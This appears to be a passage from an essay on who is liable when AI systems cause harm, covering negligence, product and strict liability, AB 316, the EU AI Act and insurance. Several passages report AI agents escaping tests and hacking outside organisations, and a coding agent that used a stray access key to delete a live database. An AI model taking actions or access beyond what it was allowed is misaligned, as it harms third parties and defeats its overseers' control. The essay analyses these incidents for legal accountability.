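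Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work. If a dispatcher had carelessly cut off the hospital, the utility would be liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised that dispatcher perfectly. But a machine is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong). If the system makes the same mistake, the utility is not vicariously liable, and the families lose what would have been their easiest claim. Burton and colleagues point out that this rewards firms for replacing employees with machines, even where the machines are more dangerous.

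One proposed statute would treat the system as a person only to make its user liable. A court could then ask whether a competent dispatcher would have cut the line. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject that comparison as a way of assigning blame, but it is less troubling as a test for liability, because nobody has to believe that the machine understood anything. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* goes further, favouring real legal duties for AI agents without any rights, since courts generally cannot judge whether an act was lawful unless the actor has some legal status.

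The families could also sue the developer under product liability. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Software may not count as a product unless the developer supplied it on a physical medium. The developer can also escape liability if the defect arose after the developer supplied the product, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

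The developer would argue that the system was sound when delivered and learned to neglect the hospital later, which is a legal version of Matthias's argument. The families' best reply is that a system able to learn this was already defective when it arrived. Burton and colleagues allow for that reply when the learning design is at fault, though they expect it to be hard to prove.

Under strict liability in its purest form, the families have to prove only that the system caused the deaths, not that anyone was careless or that the system was defective. Courts have traditionally reserved this rule for unusually dangerous things such as explosives and wild animals.

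| Claim | What the families must prove | Likely result if everyone took care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the utility | Carelessness and a foreseeable kind of harm | They lose |
| Vicarious liability, against the utility | A wrong by an employee | They lose, because no employee committed one |
| Product liability, against the developer | A defect in the system | Uncertain, because the defect may lie in how the system learns |
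| Strict liability, against either | That the system caused the deaths | They win |

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute. Suppose that each year the system saves the utility €2 million but, even with all reasonable precautions, does €3 million more harm than dispatchers would. Under negligence the utility pays for none of that harm and keeps the system, whereas strict liability makes it pay for all of the harm and gives it a reason to go back to dispatchers.

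The strict rule can also discourage owners from adopting safer systems. The owner of a system that prevents ten deaths a year and causes two may have to make two large payments but receive nothing for the deaths prevented. A utility might therefore keep a less safe method. Applying the same strict rule to dispatchers and machines would remove much of this problem, which is the idea behind what Burton and colleagues call "tech neutrality".

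### "The AI did it"

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount. In February 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered it to pay him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal member wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (paragraph 27, quoted by Low, 2024, in *Re*). The case is famous for this supposed argument, although the wording comes from the tribunal member and not the airline. He called it a remarkable submission and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website.

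Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind any other court, and the law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and rather superficially analysed. The decision also rests on fault, because the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that an occasional wrong answer was not negligent.

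California enacted a similar rule in AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with that defence.

The ban still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and how far someone else was at fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this, after TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that it would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In the power case, the utility could not argue that it escapes liability because the system acted on its own, but it could still argue that no one could have foreseen the effect of the generator tests. Foreseeability is the part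 of Matthias's argument that matters here. The statute is more useful against agency laundering, because it makes the utility defend what its own people did.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had falsely alleged, among other things, that a publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge (LG München I, 2026). Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

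PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for not treating the summaries like ordinary search results: the summaries are in Google's own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

That last reason is a better argument for liability than for blame. A victim's need for a culprit does not make anybody guilty, but courts and legislatures can decide who should bear a loss. But an injunction of this kind is provisional, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the ruling.

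Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies were liable for human writers and doctors but not for machines doing the same work, they would have a strong reason to prefer the machines.

### Europe in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would remove several obstacles to the families' claim against the developer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that the directive explicitly counts software and AI as products. A developer can be liable for a defect that arises after delivery if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively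 difficult.

The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December. If the utility bought its system earlier, the families would normally have to rely on the old rules. The directive also targets manufacturers, so it gives the families little recourse against a utility that only used the product.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped there by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to link a defendant's carelessness to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. For now, a family suing the utility for negligence depends on national law.

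The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties before any harm occurs. It classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee, override and stop them. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision, but a utility would struggle to argue that an operator with eight seconds to act was overseeing the system effectively.

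Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for a system like the utility's. People harmed before the duties apply cannot rely on them.

The Commission's powers over the developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first test of these powers is likely to involve two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

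According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A Taiwanese report by 黃 (2026), *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, adds that each company has now answered two rounds of questions. The second round covered how many incidents there had been and how many had affected the EU. A spokesman declined to make the number public.

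Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. But the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not found either company in breach.

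The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Irish lawyer Barry Scannell considers this exemption very clear. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. However, nobody intended these models to hack Hugging Face. The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

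The official's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a hacked company suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was for sale. Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording. If he is right, the Act has a gap, because developers use their newest and least understood models internally first. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was also internal. But other laws still apply to agents exempt from the AI Act, and a company hacked by an escaped agent can still sue.

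### Far from the harm

In the Just Security article *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for AI model developers. For example, a developer may supply a general model to a software company, which builds an agent and sells it to a utility. The developer has never heard of the hospital the utility serves, and can say that the software company and the utility chose the agent's job, settings and safeguards.

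*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 that shows how hard it can be to assign liability. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had a problem with its login details, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the firm's live database. PocketOS could blame Cursor for the agent's design or Anthropic for the model, and both could ask why such a powerful key was in that file.

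Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 and the AI Act both assume a simple chain in which one company develops a system and another deploys it. Srinivasan wants legislators to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that make an agent's actions traceable. Such records would help in the PocketOS case, though even a perfect record would not settle which company should have prevented what the agent did.

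There is a good argument for holding developers liable even when they are far from where the harm occurs. According to an article on Lawfare, they are usually best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost through their prices. The argument is weaker when the harm depends on local facts that no model developer could have known, such as which line fed the hospital.

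Courts have begun to allow claims against the companies that supply AI tools, as well as those that use them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an American case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The theory was that the software acted as the employers' agent, so Workday could be directly liable. Vendors and customers often divide the risk by contract, but such a contract does not bind job applicants, who never signed it.

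American criminal law leaves a wider gap, because many serious offences require intent, including those under the main US hacking law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Trump administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules.

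Two proposals in Congress would change who pays. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer pay if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that uses an online job platform to hire people who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. The workers are innocent, the agent has no mind that could be guilty, and the user may have asked for something legal. Krook suggests strict criminal liability for some risks that are common knowledge, and for developers whose systems cause public harm. This would work much like a large fine for companies, but applying it to individuals would raise the old objection to punishing people who did nothing wrong.

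### Governments, proof and very large losses

When a government runs the system, the people it harms may have nobody they can sue. The US government allows claims for its employees' negligence, with broad exceptions. One covers decisions that involve policy judgement, even if officials abused their discretion. Others cover combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. At least the last of these would apply to the families in Minab. AB 316 does affect public bodies in California, and the Senate analysis warned that state and local agencies using AI could face more claims and higher insurance costs.

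A defendant that can be sued may still escape liability because of how courts treat causation. English courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the death. Suppose a patient would have had a 40% chance of surviving with the power on and has none without it. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the family gets nothing. If a system cuts the power to a hundred such patients over several years, about forty people die who would have lived, and the utility pays for none of them, even though the rule may seem a reasonable way to handle doubt about a single patient. Because an AI system makes the same kind of decision so often, a court could use its overall record to measure the damage. Awarding each family 40% of full damages would make the utility's total payments roughly match the harm it caused.

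Courts sometimes limit a provider's liability because a failure could cause more damage than anyone could pay for. In July 1977 a blackout cut power to most of New York City, and Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on an unlit staircase in his building. Another case had already established that the power company, Consolidated Edison, was grossly negligent. New York's highest court still ruled in 1985 that the company owed Strauss no duty, because his landlord held the contract for electricity in the shared parts of the building. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. This reason for limiting liability becomes stronger as more people depend on a service.

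In California, a utility can be liable for a fire its equipment starts even if it was not careless. After wildfires in 2017 and 2018, the power company PG&E faced claims of around $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy. It later agreed to give victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares, so even under a liability rule that favoured victims, their compensation depended partly on the company's share price.

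Insurance is the usual answer to this problem. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes an automated vehicle's insurer pay the victim directly. This works partly because every driver must be insured, but Burton and colleagues note that English law requires insurance in very few other areas.

Car accidents also suit insurers because they happen one at a time. If a thousand utilities use the same AI system, they could all install the same faulty update, and an insurer covering them would face every claim at once. For nuclear power, the United States combines private insurance with a pool that every reactor operator must pay into after a serious accident. Together they cover about $16 billion in damages, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. A similar arrangement could work for AI in critical functions if governments set it up before an accident. It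 would also give each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety.

Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because a report that identifies a danger can become evidence that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is inadequate, and that governments or neutral experts must check beforehand that developers are looking for such risks. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to look as carelessness in itself, but a judge cannot easily tell which tests a developer chose not to run.

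### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Lawmakers have dealt with unpredictable agents before. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They would sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous a system is and whether someone can be held accountable for it.

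| | Someone is accountable | No one is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: New York City's business chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The scheme compares AI systems to animals. The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and pays for them. Pit bulls need closer regulation, people mostly tolerate foxes, and medieval communities eliminated wolves. The utility's grid system would count as a pit bull. The scheme gives regulators a clear rule that no system classed as a wolf may run a critical function.

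Deciding which animal a system resembles is harder. Farrar presents the agents that hacked Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI is known to have built and run them. A pit bull that chews through its lead still belongs to its owner. If escaping made it a wolf, owners would stop being responsible for their dogs when they failed to control them.

Under older English law, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger was liable for any harm it did, however careful the keeper had been. The keeper of a tame animal was liable without fault only if they already knew that the animal was vicious. A dog's owner could therefore be excused for the first harm no one foresaw, but not for later ones. With AI, the first failure of one system should count as a warning to everyone who owns the same system.

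### Paid, but not answered

Burton and colleagues distinguish a liability gap, in which victims bear the loss, from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is morally accountable. Either can exist without the other. A no-fault insurance payment to the patients' families would close the liability gap but not the responsibility gap. In Robodebt, investigators named people who were at fault, but taxpayers paid.

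A lawsuit can force the truth out, as the subpostmasters' case against the Post Office did. But most claims settle before judgment, and a settlement often lets the defendant pay without admitting anything. A utility may pay more than a claim is worth to keep damaging configuration records out of court, and List's guarantor would be tempted to do the same.

In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, who had joined the company months after the fire, said "guilty" in court for each of the dead as their photographs appeared on a screen. The company was fined about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

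The EU's AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation from the deployer. A benefits claimant could use this right if an AI system cut off their payments. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, so the families of patients who died in a power cut could not use it.
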